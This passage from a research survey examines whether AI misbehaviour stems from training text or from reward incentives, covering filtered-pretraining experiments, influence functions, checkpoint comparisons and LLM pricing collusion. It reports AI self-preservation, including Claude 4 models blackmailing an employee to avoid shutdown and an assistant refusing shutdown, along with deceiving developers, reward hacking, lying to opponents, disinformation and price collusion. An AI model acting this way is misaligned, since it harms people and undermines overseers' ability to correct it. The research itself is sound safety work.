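*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on text about AI to test whether models misbehave partly because so much of their training text describes AIs that misbehave. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a further stage called midtraining used 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality documents.

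One model was trained on the whole corpus. For a second, the researchers removed documents using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", were enough on their own to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating randomly chosen documents that had passed the filter. The last two models were trained on the whole corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes decision. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

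The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the developers would not want the model to take it. Misaligned actions included deceiving the developers and avoiding shutdown. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents described situations from the 2,671 questions based on articles. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

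| Training text | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents. The bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points, and only on questions with matching documents.

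Scores near 50% are hard to interpret on this test because each question appears with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which may have raised its score toward 50% and widened the gap with the filtered model. Each condition also had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

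The last column shows the models after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples still did best. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the instruction. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make such behavior easier to correct in post-training.

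The timing of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers added bad examples only during midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action on 67% of the article questions. When they added them in a final billion tokens of training after midtraining, the figure was 74%. After post-training, both models still chose the misaligned action more often than the unfiltered model, at about 42% and 43%. These late additions used only about a tenth as much synthetic text as the run with bad examples throughout, so an experimenter who adds examples late will probably overestimate the effect of similar text in ordinary pretraining.

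### What the remaining misbehavior means

Incentives do not explain the 31% of misaligned choices that remained after filtering. The base models had received no reward training, and neither answer to the questions carried a reward.

Stories about people are a more likely source of the behavior that remained. The filter removed stories about robots that deceive their makers but kept stories about employees who lie to save their jobs, and a model can apply what it learned from the latter when a question describes it as an AI. Some of the remaining behavior could also come from confusion. On personality questions, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. To show that incentives contribute, an experimenter would have to vary the rewards as well as the text.

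The study also doesn't test group behavior. Each question asks for a single choice, with no other agent to react to it, and models of this size can't handle the long tasks in which agents would share findings or report cheaters.

### Adding examples to more capable models

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested how adding documents to the training text affects play between agents. From 1,625 scenarios of people using AI chatbots, they generated sets of four documents that shared a task, setting and genre but differed in the users' predominant motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers or other legitimate goals, or just finishing the task. For example, a researcher might use a chatbot to review a field for the public's benefit in one version and to mislead funders in another. They then trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3-32B on the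 documents for each motive.

In one test, each model had $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When the record showed that a person had returned little in ten exchanges, the model trained on documents about helpful users sent about $4.30, and the one trained on documents about exploitative users sent $0.08. But the second model sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. The documents had made it distrust people specifically, rather than send less in every case.

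In another test, groups of five agents drew on a shared resource that they could exhaust. When one agent had been trained on documents about exploitative users and the other four were ordinary, all 15 groups ran out before the end of the 12 simulated months. When the documents were about helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted. The rules were the same, so the difference must come from the documents, which described people using chatbots, not agents managing a resource. This is strong evidence that training text can change how a whole group fares, even through a single member. It doesn't show that ordinary text about people is why existing agents cooperate or cheat.

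Reward training may weaken such effects. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on the good examples from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the bad ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had reward training in mathematics, coding and related reasoning. On the original questions, the models ranked as expected, though with smaller differences. On tests of agents, such as coding problems that are impossible to pass without cheating, the three models' average scores were about the same.

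In chat tests, both kinds of example generally improved behavior compared with the third copy, which had neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient to the model. If so, the topic mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. A fourth copy trained on unrelated documents would have helped test this, because the third copy had no extra text.

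Anthropic added training examples to investigate why Claude 4 models, in a fictional scenario, threatened to expose an employee's affair to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". As evidence, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test, models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

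These results fit the explanation, but good examples could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues didn't retrain a model without the suspected stories. They also argue that rewards were not the source, because behavior kept improving during reward training. But that training specifically rewarded harmlessness, so other rewards, such as those for completing tasks, could still have encouraged blackmail in Claude 4.

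### Tracing an output back to documents

Before retraining, an experimenter has to guess which documents matter. Influence functions can help, because they estimate how much each training document changed a particular output. For a corpus of $N$ sentences or documents, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the estimate as

$$f(\hat{\theta}_{-i}) - f(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

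Here $\hat{\theta}$ denotes the trained model's parameters, and $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ denotes the parameters it would have had without document $i$. If $f$ is the loss on the output, the left side is the rise in loss from leaving the document out. The loss is higher when the model gives the output a lower probability.

On the right, the vector $g_i$ lists how the loss on document $i$ changes as each parameter increases slightly, and $q$ lists the same for the output. If the two vectors point in similar directions, training on the document also made the output more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and its inverse gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the corpus tightly constrains.

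A model with two parameters and 1,000 training documents might have $g_i$ = (2, 4), $q$ = (3, 2), and a loss that curves by 1 along the first parameter and by 4 along the second. The first parameter contributes 3 × 2 / 1 = 6, and the second contributes 2 × 4 / 4 = 2. Dividing the total of 8 by 1,000 gives 0.008, so the output would be about 0.8% less likely without document $i$. Real models have billions of parameters, so $H$ is too large to invert exactly and researchers use approximations.

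*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a model with 52 billion parameters. A user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning. The training text with the most influence on this answer was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The second most influential was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, watched by a snake. For a much smaller model, the top texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing".

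The desert story suggests that an AI's objection to shutdown can draw on human stories about survival. A filter aimed at stories about AI would leave that story in the corpus. The evidence is only suggestive because Grosse and colleagues searched a fraction of the pretraining text, analyzed the pretrained model rather than the assistant developers made from it, and didn't retrain the model without the story.

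*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution about influence functions. The researchers trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. Influence functions did poorly on facts too. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one.

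Social behavior is likely to be even harder to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that tracing becomes less accurate when several documents carry the same information. If thousands of stories describe helpful colleagues, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, even if together they taught the model to help. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting documents. The estimates are therefore better for choosing which documents to remove than for proving where a behavior came from.

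For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that matched a filter for the pattern, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. After retraining, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern, with a median difference of about 12 points. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern hardly affected accuracy on the others. So the models had learned each pattern partly from sentences that didn't directly contain it.

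### How much text to remove

Similarly, a model that never read about colleagues sharing results could still learn this kind of teamwork from text about parents teaching children or neighbors lending tools. The experimenter therefore has to decide how broad the filter should be.

| What the filter removes | What could still teach sharing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that share findings | Stories about human colleagues | The filter changes too little |
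| Anyone who shares findings at work | Friends and families who help each other | The model loses a lot of scientific and technical text |
| Any kind of helping or cooperation | Very little | The model no longer understands other agents well enough to play |

Ideally, the experimenter trains a separate model with each filter. If sharing falls with the second filter but not the first, the examples that matter are about people, not AI. If it falls only with the third, the model may have lost the ability to share rather than the habit. The experimenter can check this by asking the model what its partner needs and which action would earn more.

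Filtering out a specialized subject tends to lower a model's general ability only slightly. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* averaged 48% on seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text on dangerous biology, compared deleting every flagged document with having a second program review some of them first. Deleting them all removed more of the dangerous knowledge and lowered general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point. But people write about cooperation far more often, so we should expect filtering it out to lower general ability more.

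Removing passages instead of whole documents would preserve more harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that models can learn from short stretches of text, and that removing whole documents to catch those stretches discards a lot of harmless text. If two characters share their notes on one page of a novel, the experimenter could delete that page and keep the rest. A list of blocked words won't find every such page, just as it misses reworded copies of a test problem.

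Even with a careful filter, the experiment needs a control model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed. Suppose agents share in 60% of runs with the original text, 52% after random removal, and 35% after removing the examples. Of the 25-point drop, 8 points come from training on less varied text and 17 from losing the examples. Tice and colleagues had no such control. Their filter removed 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, including articles on software, biology and the military, so we can't be sure that losing the stories about AI caused the whole 14-point fall.

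Random removal doesn't control for subject matter, because it takes out less text about workplaces than the real filter does. Matched documents like those in *Social Priors* are better. The experimenter could rewrite each account of one colleague sharing a result with another so that the second finds it independently, which removes the sharing but keeps nearly the same subject and vocabulary. Having the first colleague refuse to help would be worse, because it would add examples of the opposite behavior.

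These experiments are expensive. One training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which the researchers priced at $35,000. Three runs each for the original text, the filtered text and the random control would cost about $315,000, and the resulting models would still be too weak for most group tasks. It would be cheaper to use an existing model that lacks the examples for some other reason, such as a vintage model trained only on text from before a chosen date. That would exclude modern writing about AI, but the older text would still contain descriptions of human teamwork.

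## Comparing checkpoints before and after reward training

Retraining a model on filtered text is expensive, but some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. An experimenter can run the same game with the base model, the model after it has learned from demonstrations, and the model after preference or reward training to see at which stage a behavior appears.

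If the base model already shares its findings, later reward training can't have created that behavior, though it may make it more common. If sharing appears only during reward training, the model may have learned it from the rewards, or the rewards may have reinforced something it had learned from text but rarely did.

Rare behavior is hard to rule out. A base model that shares in none of 1,000 runs could still have a true sharing rate of up to about 0.3%, which is often sufficient for reward training to strengthen the behavior.

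### Cooperation at three stages of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven model lineages: the base model, the model after training on demonstrations, and the model after a later training stage. The later stage used preferences between pairs of answers in four lineages and rewards in the other three. Copies of each checkpoint played one another in seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. The prompt included the chance of another round (99%), an instruction to aim for long-run points, and a record of either the last two rounds or the last forty.

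Agents cooperated less when they could see more of the past. In the six games with two possible actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after training on demonstrations, and 11 after preference or reward training. One possible reason is that agents stop cooperating when they see a defection, their partners see them stop, and neither side readily starts again.

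Most of the change came after training on demonstrations, which added 6.9 points to the decline (95% interval about 0.2 to 13.7). The later stage added another 2.8 points, but the 95% interval for that increase includes zero. In one lineage, InternLM2, the decline was smaller after demonstrations than before.

The models' responses to payoffs changed in a similar way. The public-goods game works like the shared-pot game in Teo's study, except that each player has a single unit to keep or contribute. The top row shows the return, which is the amount every player receives for each unit contributed. A player who contributes therefore loses a net 0.2 units at a return of 0.8, and 0.6 at a return of 0.4. The table gives the average contribution rate with the forty-round history. The last column shows the drop in percentage points along a straight line fitted to the four rates.

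| Return per unit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 2.9 |
| After demonstrations | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% | 9.8 |
| After preferences or rewards | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% | 10.5 |

Base models hardly reacted to the cost of contributing, while the trained models contributed less as it rose. Nearly all of this change was there before any reward training, so the models' own reward training can't explain most of it. A model may have copied a habit of weighing costs from its demonstrations, or it may have become better at following instructions, including the instruction to aim for points. If a reward-trained model wrote the demonstrations, the model trained on them may also be imitating behavior that rewards produced.

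The later stage doesn't test the game's incentives either, because it rewarded things like preferred answers and correct mathematics, never points in a social dilemma. In a longer comparison of one lineage, Nemotron-Cascade, cooperation in the six games fell from 54% in the base model to 39% after training on human preferences. It was back up to 57% after the next two stages, which rewarded following instructions and solving mathematical problems, and finished at 54%. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have suggested that training had no effect on cooperation.

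### Giving every checkpoint the same past

When copies of a checkpoint play each other, changing the checkpoint also changes the partners, so a small difference in behavior can grow over 200 rounds. To separate each checkpoint's own tendencies from this feedback, Liu and colleagues also gave different checkpoints identical records of past play and asked each for a single decision.

In one of these tests, models were told either that the round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about sharing a limited resource, a likely next round raised restraint by 6 points for base models, 14 after training on demonstrations and 25 after the later stage, which fits a growing response to incentives. But in the public-goods game, the average effect was close to zero for base models, slightly positive after training on demonstrations and slightly negative after the later stage.

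In another test, agents played a final public-goods round with or without access to the past records. An agent maximizing only its own points would contribute nothing in either case. Models trained on demonstrations contributed 52% of the time without the records and 36% with them. After reward training, they contributed 47% and 35% of the time. People also tend to give less when others have contributed little, so the drop looks more like copied reciprocity than a calculation of payoffs. However, its size varied widely between lineages.

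### Giving every model the same practice

Some base models may have habitually picked a certain label or position, whatever it meant, instead of playing the games. In three of the seven lineages, the base model contributed about 99% of the time whatever the return. One of them, SmolLM2, also cooperated more than 99% of the time in the other four games where all players have the same two options. But in the traveler's dilemma, where two players do best together by both making high claims, it almost always chose a claim near the minimum. Such a habit could produce both SmolLM2's high cooperation and its low claims.

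A difference between checkpoints may therefore reflect how familiar each one is with the type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this problem with 56 base models and two tests, one of general knowledge (MMLU) and one of school mathematics (GSM8K). They modeled a base model's accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

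where $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was 7 points on the knowledge test and 19 on the mathematics test.

They then trained every model on the same set of similar questions. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which suggests that it had come mostly from more training on such questions. As a check, they trained only some of the older models on these questions, which created a similar gap. The gap closed when they trained all of them. After this training, abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models appeared more gradually and in smaller models.

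The same correction should help with social games. Every checkpoint could practice on thousands of questions such as "If the other player chooses B, which choice earns you more?", with the labels and their order randomized. The practice should leave out the behavior under study, choosing between cooperation and defection, because it would otherwise teach one or the other. If base models still ignored the cost of contributing after this training, unfamiliarity with payoff tables would be a much less likely explanation.

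Even base models may have had some of this practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of some Qwen and OLMo models included instruction data in pretraining. Later models from both families are among the base models in *COOPSHIFT*, so the effect of demonstrations could be larger than the comparison suggests.

### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve even when the rewards are random. So an increase in a behavior during reward training doesn't by itself show that the model learned the behavior because it was rewarded.

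Before reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 49.4% of 500 test problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random, with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

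The difference seems to come from what the models did before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. Rewarding correct answers also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers before the training, but it was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without. Writing code more often would not have helped it.

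Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit built into the training method. To keep each update small, the method stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set proportion, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by that proportion.

Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. Beyond that, lucky rewards have no effect, while unlucky ones still push it down. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its upper limit at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. If either token falls too far, lucky rewards push it back up. On average, random rewards therefore favor what the model already does often. When the researchers removed the limit, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, depending on the random seed (the number that sets a run's random draws). *Exploration vs Exploitation*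 (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with such a limit mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices.

Data leakage may also have contributed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated test data makes results like these unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes random rewards as activating memorized shortcuts. But under either explanation, the rewards only brought out something the model had learned in pretraining.

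The same could happen with group behavior. If a model tends to share findings, reward training might make it share more even if sharing never affected the reward. An experimenter can check this with a shuffled-reward arm, an extra training run that computes the real rewards and then shuffles them among the attempts, so that they no longer depend on what the model did. The rates below are invented.

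| Checkpoint | Runs in which agents share |
|---|---|
| Base | 4% |
| After demonstrations | 20% |
| After shuffled rewards | 30% |
| After real rewards | 60% |

Reward training raised sharing from 20% to 60%, a gain of 40 points. Training with shuffled rewards raised it by 10 points, so only the other 30 are evidence that sharing spread because it was rewarded. They don't show that the rewards created sharing, because the base model already shared in 4% of runs.

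### Training language models against each other

The most direct way to study the effect of incentives on a group is to train its members on the payoffs of the game they are playing. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did this with three two-player dilemmas, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its actions labeled A and B. Before training, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all cooperated more in this game than purely greedy players would. When the researchers rewarded each agent for its own payoff, all the models drifted toward greedy play.

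In another game, two agents divided coins that were worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Each agent had private information about who valued the coins more, and could send one message before claiming coins. Agents rewarded for their own payoffs reported this information honestly but then claimed all the coins, earning 27.5 per round on average. When the researchers rewarded each agent for the pair's total, the agents left most of the coins to whoever valued them more and earned 49.9. The starting model and the game were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. This is strong evidence of an incentive effect, though the model may well have learned both greed and generosity from human text.

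However, the payoffs alone did not determine whether agents learned to play greedily. Piche and colleagues also tried a training method with an added term for how each agent's actions affect its partner's results. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned 2.96 per round, close to the payoff for steady cooperation. Agents trained without the term earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection.

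Training can also produce behavior whose origin is harder to determine. When one agent trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in the coin game, it learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by lying about which of them valued the coins more. To find out whether the reward created this lie or strengthened an existing tendency to tell it, an experimenter would need to count how often the model told it before reward training.

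In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for audiences. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. Harmful content was more common after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. The share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Some large relative increases were small in absolute terms. The share of misleading sales pitches, for example, rose 57%, but only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

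El and Zou report no control without competition. Training a model on its own writing might change how often it misleads people, even if nobody selected the winning pitches. A suitable control would train another copy on the same number of pitches, picked at random. If misleading pitches rose just as much in that copy, the customers' choices would not be the cause. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares training with and without rivals, but its negotiating programs were not language models. The program trained alone made far fewer deals once it had to compete for scarce partners, while the one trained against rivals avoided that drop.

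Other studies vary the reward or the starting point. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), agents learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that influence. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that models reached equilibrium much more often after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning combined correct answers, feedback from a language model and preferences, so we can't attribute the result to the games' payoffs alone.

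*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave agents the same reward but different initial habits. One agent solved problems and another criticized its answers before a judge. Solvers told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction, because the reward worked against it, and became indistinguishable from ordinary solvers. But when the judge was weak, critics told to misbehave kept inventing errors, because the judge believed them and the reward therefore didn't discourage the habit.

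### A checklist for comparing checkpoints

- Use the same prompts, answer format and sampling settings at every stage. Try giving the base model a few worked examples too, since Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains credited to reward training should at least beat what better prompting achieves for free.
- Give every checkpoint the same practice with payoff tables, and check that it understands them before it plays.
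- Test each checkpoint on the same past records as well as in live play. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player's effort is enough for everyone, the models in *COOPSHIFT* cooperated slightly more after the later stage than after demonstrations in single decisions, but 7 points less in repeated play.
- Repeat the training with several seeds. Two of the eight seeds that Piche and colleagues used with their cooperative method still ended in greedy play.
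- Train one arm on shuffled rewards, and another on a reward that favors the opposite behavior.
- Use more than one model family. If Shao and colleagues had tested only Qwen models, random rewards would have looked like a general way to improve mathematical reasoning.

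## Running learners that have never seen human examples

Every checkpoint of a language model, including the base model, has learned from human text, whereas a from-scratch learner begins with random or uninformative settings and changes its behavior only in response to rewards. If such learners arrive at the same behavior as a group of language models, copying people was not necessary to produce it. This is the closest equivalent to an independent origin in biology, although people still choose the learner's environment, actions and rewards.

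Pricing offers the best comparison, because economists have put from-scratch learners and language models in the same simulated market.

### How simple learners came to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm 1's share of the customers is

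$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying from neither firm. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, which we call the competitive price. The monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit, is about 1.92. With 100 customers, the profits are as follows.

| | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
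|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| A cuts its price to 1.65, B stays at 1.92 | 41.15 | 19.49 |

This is a social dilemma like the sharing game, and high prices can last if a price cut sets off a price war. If B responded to the cut by charging 1.47 permanently, A would gain from cutting only if it valued each period's profit less than about 39% as much as the previous period's.

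The firms' agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimates. Each cell holds the long-run profit that the agent expects from charging a certain price, given the two prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs of previous prices and 3,375 cells. After each period, the agent updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

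Here $s$ is the previous pair of prices, $p$ is the price the agent charged, $\pi$ is its profit, and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. Suppose a cell holds 500, the agent earns 30, and its highest estimate for the next period is 520. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new value is 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 520) = 503.6. The agent picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. It has no built-in information about demand or collusion, and the two agents can't send each other messages.

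Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi_N$ is the profit at the competitive price and $\pi_M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the setting they studied most closely.

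High prices alone don't show that the agents were responding to incentives, because the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the other agent dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

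They also changed the incentives by lowering the weight on future profit to 0.35. The gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse list of prices. Agents with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and their gains were also modest. The learners therefore raised prices mainly where punishment could sustain high prices, which is strong evidence for the incentive explanation.

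The payoffs did not determine the exact prices and punishments, which differed from session to session, as we would expect in a game with many equilibria. When the researchers paired trained agents with new partners, the gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered almost to its former level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### How much depends on the algorithm

At a typical setting, learning took about 850,000 periods, or 97 years for a firm that changes its price every hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that collusion this slow to learn is useless to firms. They add that both firms must adopt the same algorithm with the same settings at the same time, which suggests that they would first need an explicit cartel agreement. These are good reasons to doubt that Q-learning threatens real markets, but they matter less for the question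 of origin, since the learners still came to collude without human examples.

It would matter more if the high prices were a learning error. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared agents that learn only from the price they charged with agents that also work out what other prices would have earned. When future profit had no weight, the second type priced competitively, while the first could end up close to the monopoly price. Fear of a price war can't explain this, because a price war would reduce only future profit, which these agents ignored. A likelier reason is that an agent tries a low price at a bad moment, records a poor result, and rarely tries it again.

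*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) concludes that Q-learners without memory should reach the competitive equilibrium if they explore enough, but that this can take an extremely long time when they weigh the future heavily. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyzes how Q-learners lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. For agents with memory, the forced price cuts partly address the objection that high prices result from too little exploration. In about half of the sessions at the main setting, each agent's strategy was also an exact best reply to the other's, and on average the agents' profit fell only 0.2% short of what was possible.

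Learners other than table-based Q-learning often collude less. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers also use to train language models, moved toward competitive prices in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO and a neural-network version of Q-learning also colluded less than table-based Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), table-based Q-learning colluded in every type of market, but the results for neural-network learners depended on the market.

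A more modern learner can collude faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic agents, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses the price. Unlike a learner that stores each price's value in a table, these agents can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. Punishments made price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations.

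The payoffs in this market make collusion possible, but only some capable learners end up colluding.

### Language models in the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learners with agents based on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes, then set a price. The agents couldn't communicate, and nothing in the prompt suggested collusion.

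The two prompts both made long-run profit the top priority. One, the profit prompt, added that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermines profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, added that pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Over 21 runs with each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's.

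The undercutting prompt gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, all 20 answers in each group were yes. The payoffs were also the same across prompts, so the difference in prices must come from how the model reacts to the wording.

The agents' notes suggest that their prices partly reflected concern about price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about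 undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

Newer models still do this, though to different degrees. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2. Its agents earned an average of 27.19 per period, a profit gain of (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 43%.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was below that level. A warning in the prompt reduced the high prices somewhat. Subtracting expected damages for overcharging from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, so these agents did respond to payoffs.

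Language models also respond to how much they are told to value the future. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above the competitive level when told to weigh the future heavily, and almost exactly at it when told to consider only current profit. A milder change had no such effect on GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price went from 1.689 to 1.685.

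When Keppo and colleagues tested three patient sellers, the agents settled on a price of $2.00. This is exactly the price that maximizes three sellers' joint profit in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. But it is also a round number of the kind people like to charge, so the agents may have found the most profitable price or copied a human habit.

### What a match between the two can show

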